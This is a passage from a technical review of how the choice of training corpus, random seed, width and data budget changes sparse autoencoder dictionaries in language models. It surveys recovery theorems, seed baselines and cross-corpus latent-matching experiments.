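| Names | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Sport | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Music | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Law | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.04 | 0.74 |
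| Medicine | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Each SAE has four latents. In corpus A, the four atoms outside the top four have a combined prevalence (tail mass) of 0.18, so the threshold is 0.36, and the guaranteed prefix is numbers, dates and names. In corpus B, the tail mass is 0.14 and the threshold is 0.28, so the guaranteed prefix is code, numbers and names. Both prefixes contain numbers and names, so the matched share is at least 2/4. If each SAE learned exactly its four most common atoms, dates would also match, and the only orphans would be sport in A and code in B.

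An atom can lose its guarantee without becoming rarer. Suppose sixteen narrower atoms, each with a prevalence of 0.01, replace the sport atom in corpus A. The tail mass rises to 0.27 and the threshold to 0.54, so the names atom is no longer guaranteed, although it is as common as before. At a given width, the guarantee is therefore weaker for a corpus that covers many rare subjects than for a narrow one.

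### How little the theorem guarantees

Real SAEs have thousands of latents, and the guarantee covers few of them. Suppose that prevalence follows a power law with exponent 2, so that $p_{(r)} = c/r^2$ for some constant $c$. The tail mass is then about $c/m$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{c}{r^2} \geq C\,\frac{c}{m} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r \leq \sqrt{m/C}$$

For a width of 16,384, this gives $128/\sqrt{C}$ atoms, which is under 1% of the dictionary when $C = 1$. The result also depends heavily on the exponent. With $C = 1$, the guarantee is about 16 atoms for an exponent of 1.5 and about 800 for an exponent of 3. For two corpora, the guarantee is even smaller unless their prefixes are identical.

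Nobody knows the smallest value of $C$ for which the theorem holds. The value that the proof constructs is far too large to be useful. With $K = 64$, the sparsity that Peng and colleagues use in their cross-corpus experiments, this value has more than 12,000 digits, so no realistic corpus has a tail mass small enough to meet the condition.

SAEs seem to do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees. Peng and colleagues report that SAEs trained on simulated data recover a much larger fraction of the atoms, and that 26–59% of latents matched across corpora in their test on text embeddings. These results are compatible with the theorem but are only weak evidence for it, because a matched share of 1% would also have been compatible. The theory makes a more testable prediction about which latents match, namely those for atoms that are common in both corpora.

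### How a corpus can change a direction

The corpus selects which atoms enter the dictionary, and if the regularity conditions fail, it can also change the dictionary's directions. For example, an SAE trained only on Python cannot reliably separate "code" from "Python". Every group of inputs that contains one atom also contains the other, so the last step of the proof cannot isolate either. Peng and colleagues compare this to someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins a single word for both. They call a latent that mixes several atoms a molecule.

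If two atoms at right angles always occur together with equal strength, a single latent can represent both, and its cosine with each is 0.71. If an SAE trained on another corpus has a separate latent for each atom, both latents narrowly pass the usual threshold of 0.7, but one-to-one matching can pair only one of them with the merged latent. If a single latent represents three such atoms, its cosine with each is 0.58, so none of the separate latents match it.

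Atoms can also merge when they occur together often but not always. Peng and colleagues give the example of a "pet" atom that is active whenever a "dog" or "cat" atom is. If the dictionary has only one latent for all three, its best direction is mostly "pet" with some "dog" and some "cat", in proportions that depend on the corpus. Suppose the three atoms are at right angles to each other and have equal strength when active. If 90% of the pets in corpus A are dogs and 90% of those in corpus B are cats, the two best directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.59. Decoder matching would count both latents as orphans, although both fire on every mention of a pet.

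Peng and colleagues find apparent molecules in real SAEs. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, trained on Gemini text embeddings, a single latent responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. An SAE with 131,072 latents has a separate latent for each. Peng and colleagues treat the wider SAE's latents as stand-ins for atoms, so their analysis cannot show that those latents are indivisible. Their comparison also varies the SAE's width rather than its training text.

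For hierarchies like the pet family, Peng and colleagues prove a separate version of the theorem. It guarantees latents with the firing patterns of the parent and both children, provided that the family is common enough and the dictionary has room for all three, but it does not guarantee their directions. When the child $j$ is active only if the parent $i$ is, the same vector can be written in many ways:

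$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\, a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i)$$

For any $\lambda \geq 0$, the latents on the right fire on exactly the same inputs as the atoms on the left, but the child latent's direction differs from its atom's. If the atoms are at right angles and $\lambda$ is just over 1, the cosine between the child latent and its atom falls below 0.7. In hierarchies, activation similarity is therefore a better guide than decoder cosine to whether two dictionaries share a concept.

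### Conditions that an optimal latent must satisfy

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) asks what must be true of any dictionary that minimises squared error plus a penalty on total activation, without making assumptions about atoms. If a small change to a latent's activations would lower the loss, the dictionary is not optimal, and this limits which latents can coexist.

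For two latents $d$ and $d'$ that are sometimes off together, the condition is

$$\max_{t:\, z_d(t)=0} \frac{z_{d'}(t)}{\bar{z}_{d'}} \;\geq\; 1 - \cos\theta$$

where $\bar{z}_{d'}$ is the average strength of $d'$ over all tokens and $\theta$ is the angle between the two decoder directions. If the directions are at right angles, $d'$ has to reach its average strength at least once while $d$ is off. A "labrador" latent that never fires while the "dog" latent is off always fails, unless the two directions are identical. The optimal dictionary would avoid this pair through splitting or absorption, so that the latents no longer fire together.

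A related condition is that a concept missing from the dictionary can stay in the reconstruction error only if it varies enough while each latent is off. For example, if the dictionary has a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent, the optimum tilts the "dog" direction towards labradors. How far it tilts would depend on the labradors in the corpus.

Both conditions depend on how latents fire on particular text, so a dictionary can satisfy them on one corpus and violate them on another. Dorrell tests this with an SAE of 24,576 latents, trained on OpenWebText at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Roughly 3,700 latents fire on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violates the condition on OpenWebText or English Wikipedia. Some pairs violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on code.

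The failing pairs show how other text changes the relations between latents. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia it fires widely, including every time a latent for words like "as" fires. In the Python sample, a latent for islands and beaches fires only within indentation, where a latent for stray spaces is also active. On OpenWebText, the island and space latents never fire together.

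The error condition gives a more graded result. Dorrell calculates a ratio that exceeds 1 when the error contains something an optimal SAE would have absorbed into a latent. Across SAEs of several widths, the ratio is 0.19–0.35 on OpenWebText and on English, French and German Wikipedia, 0.45–0.81 on the Pile, and 1.0–1.9 on code.

These tests show that a dictionary can be close to optimal for its own corpus and clearly suboptimal for another. An ideal SAE retrained on French text would have to change the failing pairs, but Dorrell did not retrain the SAE, so the tests do not show what would replace them or how many other latents would change. The pairwise test is also easy to pass. A latent that fires at constant strength on 1% of tokens has 100 times its average strength whenever it fires, so it passes if it fires once while the other latent is off. Passing on English Wikipedia therefore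 does not mean that an SAE trained there would have the same dictionary. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell derives them for an idealised dictionary without the limits of a real encoder.

### Whether there is one decomposition to find

Dorrell also proves a result that seems to contradict the recovery principle. With unlimited width, one optimal dictionary has a separate latent for every training vector, except that vectors on the same ray from the SAE's offset can share one. This is optimal because one latent pointing straight at a vector needs less total activation than two, a saving that also encourages absorption. At this limit, the dictionary would be a list of the activations in the corpus, whereas in Peng and colleagues' theory a wider dictionary recovers more of the model's atoms.

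The two results apply to different sets of dictionaries. Peng and colleagues fix the number of active latents at the true value $K$ and consider only dictionaries that satisfy the condition against cancellation. That condition excludes nearly parallel latents, and therefore any dictionary with a latent for every training vector. Standard SAE training does not enforce it. Real SAEs also have far fewer latents than training tokens, so Dorrell's limit does not describe them realistically either.

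Peng and colleagues also prove a uniqueness theorem. If atoms exist and occur in rich enough combinations, any other dictionary that describes every vector exactly, with fewer latents than there are atoms, must use at least twice as many latents on some input. However, the theorem requires every possible set of $K$ atoms to occur together somewhere, which no finite corpus could provide. It also does not show that atoms exist, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge.

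In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) define identifiability without reference to true atoms. They call an SAE identifiable if two independent training runs, with unlimited data from the same distribution, give nearly the same dictionary and activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents. They argue that standard SAEs often aren't identifiable. They also prove that a stable dictionary would not be enough, because for some dictionaries any continuous encoder can be replaced by an equally accurate one that activates different latents on some inputs.

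For example, suppose four latents point upwards and lean north, south, east and west by the same amount. A vertical vector can then be written as the sum of the north and south latents or of the east and west latents. Two SAEs could share this exact dictionary, with every decoder cosine equal to 1, and still activate different latents on the same token. The condition against cancellation rules this case out, because north plus south minus east minus west is zero.

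Only measurement can establish how often real dictionaries contain such ambiguities. Nelson and colleagues propose a weaker condition that one can check on a trained SAE. When the latents active on any two inputs are combined with arbitrary weights, the resulting vector must be about as long as the vector of weights. They prove that the activations are nearly identifiable under this condition and some further assumptions, and report that two modified SAE designs are more stable than standard TopK SAEs. The guarantee covers only the text distribution on which the condition was checked, so an SAE could be identifiable on one corpus and ambiguous on another.

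Other guarantees apply only to small dictionaries. Cui and colleagues (2026) prove, according to Dorrell, that SAEs recover very sparse features if no two of their directions have a positive cosine. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for at most $2d$ such directions. In GPT-2 small that limit is 1,536, a sixteenth of the width of the SAE that Dorrell tested.

Nelson and colleagues start from a different point, but they also have to assume that no two latents always occur together. Their definition is more practical than recovery of true atoms, which nobody can observe, because researchers can test it by training an SAE twice on the same corpus and comparing the results.

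## How much a dictionary changes when the corpus stays the same

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on identical text and found that 30% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other. The SAEs had about 131,000 latents each, reconstructed the output of an MLP sublayer in Meta's Llama 3 8B, and differed only in their random initial weights. If an SAE trained on news and one trained on code also matched on 30% of their latents, it would be hard to tell how much the training text mattered without a baseline like this one.

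### Measured seed baselines

In their most detailed experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M, using the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile. Under their strict criterion, which uses both encoder and decoder directions, the first two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Comparing each SAE with all eight others reduced the share of latents without a counterpart from 58% to about 35%. A latent without a counterpart in a comparison of two dictionaries can therefore easily be one that another run on the same text would have produced.

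Three studies from 2026 add baselines for other settings:

- Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs at layer 7 of GPT-2 on FineWeb, a large corpus of filtered web pages. For each latent, they recorded the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that had a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. This reappearance rate averaged about 0.75.
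- Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M with the Pile and counted the latents that had a counterpart in both of the other two.
- Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained much smaller dictionaries for ten models on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text.

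| Source | Model | SAE | Criterion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | TopK, 131,000 latents | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | TopK, 32,768 latents | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK, 16,384 latents | Decoder only | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | TopK, 8,192 latents | Decoder only, in both other SAEs | 64% |
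| Delisle and Tan | GPT-2 | TopK, 3,072 latents | Decoder only | 47% |
| Delisle and Tan | GPT-2 | ReLU with penalty, 3,072 latents | Decoder only | 75% |

These figures are compatible because the criterion, the site, the width and the amount of training all differ. For the same reason, researchers running a cross-corpus experiment can't take their baseline from another study.

### What raises and lowers the baseline

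The activation function strongly affects how much a dictionary changes between seeds. Paulo and Belrose first reported that SAEs with a penalty on total activation agree much more between seeds than TopK SAEs do, and the last two rows of the table show the same difference at similar sparsity. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, penalised SAEs with about 62 active latents explained less of the variance in the activations (83%) than TopK SAEs with 64 (89%).

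Allowing more active latents per token lowers the baseline stability of TopK SAEs. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable with 64 active per token, 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. With 256, most latents were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable.

The effect of width is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the share of latents that reappear in at most 5% of other runs. When width increased from 16,384 to 65,536, this share fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. No general formula converts a baseline from one width to another.

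Longer training makes more latents stable across seeds, up to a point. Among the latents that Lim and colleagues could label as clearly stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens and found that the unstable share levelled off at around 8%, so more data from the same corpus may never remove the seed's influence entirely.

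Latents that fire often are usually more reproducible. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. But Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of orphans that fired more often than the latents common to all nine SAEs.

### Less data from the same corpus

Two SAEs can also differ because one was trained on less data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied this with four SAE architectures and three models, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M. They ran FineWeb through each model and kept 1%, 5%, 10% or all of the activations, which gave training sets of 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. They then used Paulo and Belrose's criterion to match each SAE trained on less data to the one trained on 500 million tokens.

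The table gives the matched shares for ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the total number of active latents in a batch instead of fixing the number for each token.

| Model | SAE | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
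| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |

Reconstruction barely changed over the same range. Loss recovered, one measure of reconstruction, equals 1 if the model predicts the next token as well from the SAE's reconstructions as from its own activations. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, loss recovered was only 0.007 higher after 500 million training tokens than after 5 million, and only 0.002 higher than after 50 million.

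Many latents had a recognisable counterpart long before the two were closely aligned. At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the latents in the Gemma-2-2B BatchTopK SAE, but the average decoder cosine was only 0.45. A strict cosine threshold therefore makes the dictionaries look more different than they are.

These shares are not seed baselines, because each one compares an SAE trained on few tokens with one trained on many. A seed baseline at 50 million tokens would need two SAEs trained on 50 million tokens each. The SAEs also appear to have started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same position in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). This would be very unlikely if the initial weights were independent. If the weights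 were the same, independent seeds would probably give lower shares.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues write that all budgets had the same number of optimisation steps and that each selected activation was used once. With a fixed batch size, these statements can't both be true, because the budgets differ by a factor of 100. If the 5-million-token SAEs were trained for fewer steps, their low matched shares may be partly due to unfinished training.

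Comparisons between corpora need equal token budgets. If one SAE were trained on 50 million tokens of news and another on 500 million tokens of code, only 29% of their features might match even if the change of subject had no effect.

Ghosh and colleagues also varied which activations they kept. Random selection left the distribution of activations essentially unchanged. Farthest-point selection, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen, favoured long vectors and raised the average length by 29% at 5 million tokens on Gemma-2-2B. SAEs trained on farthest-point selections reconstructed activations less well, with loss recovered 0.023 lower for BatchTopK at that budget, but their latents were easier to describe in words in 79% of comparisons.

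Farthest-point selection resembles a change of corpus because it changes how often each kind of activation appears in the SAE's training data. The tables of matched shares don't separate results by selection method, so they can't be used to determine how much this reweighting changed the latents.

### Why the convergence theorem does not cover a change of corpus

Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same dictionary as the amount of data grows, under four conditions:

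- Both runs have the same objective in the limit of unlimited data. This includes the architecture, the sparsity rule and the weight given to each kind of activation.
- The average loss on each sample approaches that limit uniformly.
- Training gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss on its sample.
- All dictionaries that minimise the limiting objective are the same up to the order of their latents, and clearly different dictionaries have a clearly higher loss.

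The proof uses the second and third conditions to show that both SAEs are close to a minimum of the limiting objective. Under the fourth condition, only one dictionary is such a minimum, so both SAEs are close to it and therefore to each other.

A change of corpus breaks the first condition, because it changes the weight of each subject in the objective. The other three conditions can still hold for each corpus separately. Write $D_A$ and $D_B$ for the trained dictionaries, $D_A^*$ and $D_B^*$ for the ideal ones, and $\Delta$ for the distance between two dictionaries under the best one-to-one pairing. The triangle inequality gives

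$$\big|\Delta(D_A, D_B) - \Delta(D_A^*, D_B^*)\big| \;\leq\; \Delta(D_A, D_A^*) + \Delta(D_B, D_B^*)$$

The distance between the ideal dictionaries, $\Delta(D_A^*, D_B^*)$, is the effect of the corpus. The terms on the right are the errors from training, and they vanish only if the other three conditions hold. SAEs trained on the same corpus differ considerably, so these errors can be as large as the corpus effect. Nobody can measure the errors directly because the ideal dictionaries are unknown, but the seed baseline gives an indication of their size.

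### Where unstable latents lie

Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In their main experiment, about 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. To compare the importance of the two kinds, the researchers removed random groups of each, taking four times as many unstable latents because those fire rarely. Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more.

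Automatically generated descriptions used the word "substring" for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. Typical unstable latents responded to fragments such as "wr" at the start of a word, while some stable ones responded to phrases like "no longer". A count of orphans between two corpora could therefore include many minor latents that respond to word fragments.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents often arise because different SAEs divide the same region of activation space differently. They tested this on artificial data with 80 directions spread over a 32-dimensional space and 20 more confined to a plane within it. The SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, although different SAEs found much the same plane.

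In GPT-2, the decoder directions of unstable latents had an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they fill) of 59–65% of the full space, compared with 80–81% for stable latents. Unstable latents also seem to cluster in similar regions from run to run. A classifier trained to recognise them from their decoder directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. The main directions of the unstable set in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable sets in others, but this is weak evidence on its own, because a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain 60% of a vector's squared length on average.

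An orphan in a cross-corpus comparison could likewise lie in a region that the other dictionary covers with different latents. To check this, one could measure how much of the orphan's direction falls within the main directions of the other dictionary's unmatched latents, then repeat the measurement with a second SAE trained on the orphan's own corpus and compare the two results.

Lim and colleagues looked for properties of a single SAE that predict which latents are stable. The best predictor was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding identified the stable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency. Six properties combined reached 87%. Crowding was slightly more accurate when they used five seeds instead of three to label latents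 as stable or unstable.

Latents in crowded regions were more stable. The researchers had expected them to be less stable, because a crowded region offers more ways to place the directions. Accidental matches seem unlikely to explain the result, because the matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 between their activations. The correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03.

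The seed baseline for corpus comparisons may therefore vary by subject. An SAE trained on a corpus with a lot of code may learn many closely related programming latents, and these might then be more reproducible across seeds than its few medical ones. Lim and colleagues used only the Pile, so their results don't test this.

### Massive activations

In many models, a few coordinates of the activation vector become extremely large at certain tokens, often the first token in the text. Most of the variance then lies along a single direction, called the first principal component. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, this direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance.

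A TopK SAE can reconstruct one dominant direction in many equally good ways. Suppose the signal is $a\,v$, where $v$ is the dominant direction and $a$ its strength, and let $u$ be any direction at right angles to $v$. Two latents that lean away from $v$ by an angle $\theta$ on opposite sides reproduce it exactly:

$$a\,v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\big(\cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u\big) + \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\big(\cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u\big)$$

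Another SAE might use a direction $u'$ perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$. The cosine between any latent in one pair and any in the other is $\cos^2\theta$, which is below 0.7 once $\theta$ exceeds about 33 degrees. Both SAEs would then reconstruct the signal perfectly, but none of their latents would match. A penalty on total activation discourages such pairs, because the two latents have a combined strength of $a/\cos\theta$, while one latent along $v$ would have a strength of only $a$.

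Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In five models, 5–11% of the top 50 latents had a counterpart in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary. They then removed the dominant direction from the activations before training and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 with a counterpart rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

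Massive activations explain little of the disagreement in the rest of the dictionary. The latents that combine to rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1% of those that fire, and the dictionary-wide share was still 44–68% after the correction. It fell from 47% to 44% in GPT-2 but rose from 48% to 61% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Massive activations are the most serious problem for comparisons that give more weight to important or strongly active latents, such as the energy-weighted transport plan of Suvorikova and colleagues.

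Corpora can differ in how many massive activations they produce for reasons unrelated to their subject matter. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each sequence reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. If each document is a separate sequence, a corpus of short documents has more first tokens per million tokens than a corpus of long ones. Experiments that compare corpora should therefore use the same sequence length and treat first tokens the same way in each corpus. Leaving out first tokens isn't always enough, since the dominant direction still held 99.7% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B. If researchers remove the dominant direction instead, they should remove the same one for both corpora.

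### Correcting a cross-corpus share

The simplest correction divides the cross-corpus share by the seed baseline. Let $S_{A \to B}$ be the share of latents in an SAE trained on corpus A that have a counterpart in one trained on corpus B, and $S_{AA}$ the share that have a counterpart in a second SAE trained on A. Then

$$R_A = \frac{S_{A \to B}}{S_{AA}}$$

With a cross-corpus share of 30% and a baseline of 42%, $R_A$ is about 0.71. Since 58% of the dictionary fails to match even when the corpus stays the same, the 70% that fails to match across corpora can't all be attributed to the change of corpus. The matching rule, width, sparsity and token budget must be the same for both shares. Corpus B needs its own baseline because its dictionaries may be more or less reproducible than A's.

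It is tempting to read $R_A$ as the fraction of A's latents that survive the change of corpus, but this can be badly wrong. Let $p_j$ be the probability that latent $j$ reappears in another SAE trained on A, and suppose that switching to B multiplies this probability by $r_j$. Averaging over all latents gives

$$R_A = \frac{\sum_j p_j r_j}{\sum_j p_j}$$

The ratio $R_A$ is a weighted average of the $r_j$, with more weight on latents that are stable across seeds. For example, suppose half the latents are general, with $p_j = 0.9$, and half are specialised, with $p_j = 0.1$, so the baseline is 50%. If B preserves all the general latents and none of the specialised ones, the cross-corpus share is 45% and $R_A$ is 0.9, although half the dictionary has disappeared. If B instead preserves only the specialised latents, $R_A$ is 0.1.

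The first case is probably more realistic, because rare latents tend to be less stable and, in theory, rare concepts are also the most likely to drop out when the corpus changes. The ratio therefore probably overstates how much of a dictionary survives. It can also understate this if changing the corpus slightly tilts many directions, because a latent whose cosine falls from 0.72 to 0.68 counts as lost even though it has hardly changed.

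Another limitation of the published baselines is that Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained their SAEs on the same text in the same order, which is impossible when comparing corpora. Lim and colleagues suspect that this makes latents easier to match. Delisle and Tan's results for GPT-2 suggest that order alone matters little, since the dictionary-wide share was about 46% with the same order and 47% with different orders, but all their SAEs drew on the same 5 million activations. A fairer baseline would use separate samples of text from the same corpus as well as different initial weights.

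With enough seeds, a more direct test is to select the latents that reappear in nearly every SAE trained on corpus A and measure how often they appear in SAEs trained on corpus B. These latents vary little between seeds, so a large drop would be good evidence of a corpus effect. The test doesn't measure the effect on less stable latents.

### How many seeds are needed

Two SAEs on each corpus give a baseline but not a useful confidence interval. To estimate an interval, one can train $n$ separate groups of SAEs, each with two on A and one on B, and calculate $R_A$ for each group. If $s$ is the standard deviation of these ratios, the usual 95% confidence interval extends $9.0s$ on either side of the mean for two groups, $2.5s$ for three, $1.2s$ for five and $0.7s$ for ten.

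Comparing every SAE with every other makes better use of the training runs, but the pairs aren't independent. Nine SAEs give 36 pairs from only nine independent runs, so treating the pairs as separate measurements would make the interval too narrow. It is better to resample whole SAEs at random, with replacement, and recalculate the ratio each time. Delisle and Tan did this for the top 50 latents with ten GPT-2 SAEs, resampling the evaluation articles too, and got an interval of 5.0–8.1% around a share of 5.5%. If a resample contains the same SAE twice, one has to leave out its comparison with itself because it would match perfectly. Three SAEs allow only 10 distinct resamples and five allow 126, so five per corpus is a sensible minimum and ten is better.

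The number of seeds needed also depends on whether a claim is about a whole dictionary, a group of latents, or a single latent. If latents matched independently, a share of 42% would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points in a dictionary of 32,768 latents, but 4.9 points in a group of 100 medical latents. Claims about individual latents need far more seeds. If a latent is missing from all four SAEs trained on B, its true reappearance rate there could still be as high as 53% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). With ten SAEs the limit is 26%, and with 95, the number of comparisons that Gerasimov and colleagues made for each latent, it is 3%.

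## Experiments that swap the corpus and match latents

Seonglae Cho (2025), in *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, trained SAEs at the same site in GPT-2 small on four different corpora. Dictionaries from different corpora shared 6–29% of their latents, compared with about 55% for two SAEs trained on the same corpus from different seeds. Peng and colleagues ran a similar test on text embeddings and found that 26–59% of latents were shared. Much of the gap between the two ranges comes from the choice of corpora and from differences in how reproducible the dictionaries are.

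### Five pairs of corpora in GPT-2

Cho's SAEs reconstructed the residual stream at layer 8. Each had 12,288 latents, and a TopK rule kept 16 active per token. Cho matched latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, using the nearest-counterpart rule and a fixed threshold.

The last column divides each share by a seed baseline of 55%.

| Corpora | Matched share | Ratio to baseline |
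|---|---|---|
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6.21% | 0.11 |
| TinyStories and the Pile | 11.48% | 0.21 |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15.45% | 0.28 |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 23.56% | 0.43 |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29.48% | 0.54 |

Cho measured both baselines for only one pair of corpora, OpenWebText and TinyStories. The baselines were 54.85% and 55.65%, and the corrected ratio is 0.28 with either one. As explained earlier, this ratio is not the fraction of latents that remain when the corpus changes.

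The three lowest shares all involve TinyStories. An SAE trained on these simple children's stories has 12,288 latents, many of which may represent distinctions that hardly matter in other text. RedPajama matches the Pile better than it matches OpenWebText, which is more surprising because RedPajama consists mostly of web pages. If Cho used the first version of RedPajama, this may be because it also contains code and scientific papers, as the Pile does.

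Cho did not compare OpenWebText with the Pile, reasoning that one is a subset of the other. The Pile in fact contains a successor, OpenWebText2. The comparison would have been useful because it would have shown how much adding code, law and medicine to web text changes a dictionary.

For comparison, Cho also changed other settings while keeping the corpus fixed. The table below includes JumpReLU, an activation function that gives each latent its own learned threshold for firing.

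| Change | Share on OpenWebText | Share on TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 54.85% | 55.65% |
| TopK or BatchTopK | 53.94% | 42.80% |
| TopK or JumpReLU | 56.56% | 42.80% |
| BatchTopK or JumpReLU | 60.20% | 45.36% |
| 16 or 32 active latents | 54.95% | 49.60% |
| 32 or 64 active latents | 55.51% | 42.96% |
| 16 or 64 active latents | 42.83% | 33.06% |

Every share in this table is higher than every cross-corpus share, and Cho concluded that the dataset influences the dictionary more than the seed, the architecture or the sparsity. But replacing the Pile with RedPajama (29%) changed the dictionary only slightly more than a fourfold change in sparsity did on TinyStories (33%). Width can matter as much as the corpus. Only 26% of the latents in the OpenWebText dictionary had a counterpart in a dictionary with 3,072 latents, although 89% of the smaller dictionary's latents had a counterpart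 in the larger one.

### Weaknesses of the design

Shared initial weights probably raised the shares of latents that matched across corpora. Two SAEs of the same size and seed normally start from identical weights, which can produce matches regardless of the text. The Pile and RedPajama SAEs apparently used the same seed, since the settings table in *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* lists only seed 49 for each. A figure caption also distinguishes comparisons where "only the dataset differs" from those where the seed differs too.

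In the extreme case, a latent never fires in either SAE. Unless an auxiliary loss revives it, it receives no training signal, so it keeps its initial direction in both dictionaries and counts as a perfect match. SAEs trained from different seeds have no such matches because their initial directions differ.

This bias works against Cho's conclusion, because with independent seeds the share of latents that match across corpora would probably be even lower. The bias must be small for TinyStories and RedPajama, where only 6% of latents matched at all, but it could account for more of the 29% that matched between the Pile and RedPajama.

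The settings table seems incomplete, because it lists no JumpReLU SAE trained on OpenWebText, although the results include one. The results may also contain copying errors. On TinyStories, the share between TopK and BatchTopK is identical to the share between TopK and JumpReLU, and the seed baseline is 71.37% at widths of both 3,072 and 6,144.

Cho acknowledges that the matching rule may overestimate similarity. Paulo and Belrose found that the choice of rule made little difference, but only when comparing SAEs trained on the same text. Cho also gives a single figure for each pair of corpora, although the share of latents that match can depend on which SAE is matched to the other.

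The dictionaries were probably still changing when training ended. In a comment under the post, Cho wrote that only about 70% of latents matched between 100 million and 400 million tokens of training, even though the loss had barely moved. Longer training might raise the cross-corpus shares, but it would probably raise the seed baseline too, so its effect on the ratio is hard to predict.

Cho compared corpora only at a width of 12,288. The effect of the corpus would have been clearer at a width of 3,072, where dictionaries varied little between seeds (the seed baseline on OpenWebText was 83%).

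None of these problems is likely to reverse the main result. Each figure comes from only one pair of SAEs, but the gap between 55% and 6–29% is large, and the two clearest biases both make it look smaller.

### Seed baselines on other corpora

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs become less reproducible when their training text is unfamiliar to the model. For each of several corpora, they compared SAEs trained with different seeds, matching latents one-to-one with a cosine threshold of 0.7. One corpus was text that each model had generated itself from an empty prompt.

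In GPT-2, at the same layer and width as in the earlier study but with 48 active latents, the baseline was 54% on the Pile, 52% on FineWeb and 53% on the self-generated text. All three are within three points of 55%, which gives some support for using one baseline for all five pairs above.

In other models, the baseline can depend heavily on the corpus. For Pythia-2.8B, it was 29% on self-generated text, 22% on Alpaca and Open-Instruct (two collections of instructions with answers) and only 13% on FLAN, another such collection. Suppose an SAE trained on FLAN and one trained on Alpaca shared 10% of their latents. The ratio to the baseline would be 0.78 using FLAN's and 0.45 using Alpaca's. If a cross-corpus study measured only one baseline, the effect could therefore look much smaller or larger depending on which one it used.

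Cho and colleagues attribute the low baselines to unfamiliar text. This is plausible because Pythia had no instruction tuning. But each baseline comes from a single pair of SAEs, and the corpora differ in other ways, such as how varied they are. The effect was also much weaker in Pythia-1.4B, where the baseline was 61% on FLAN and 71% on each of the other three corpora.

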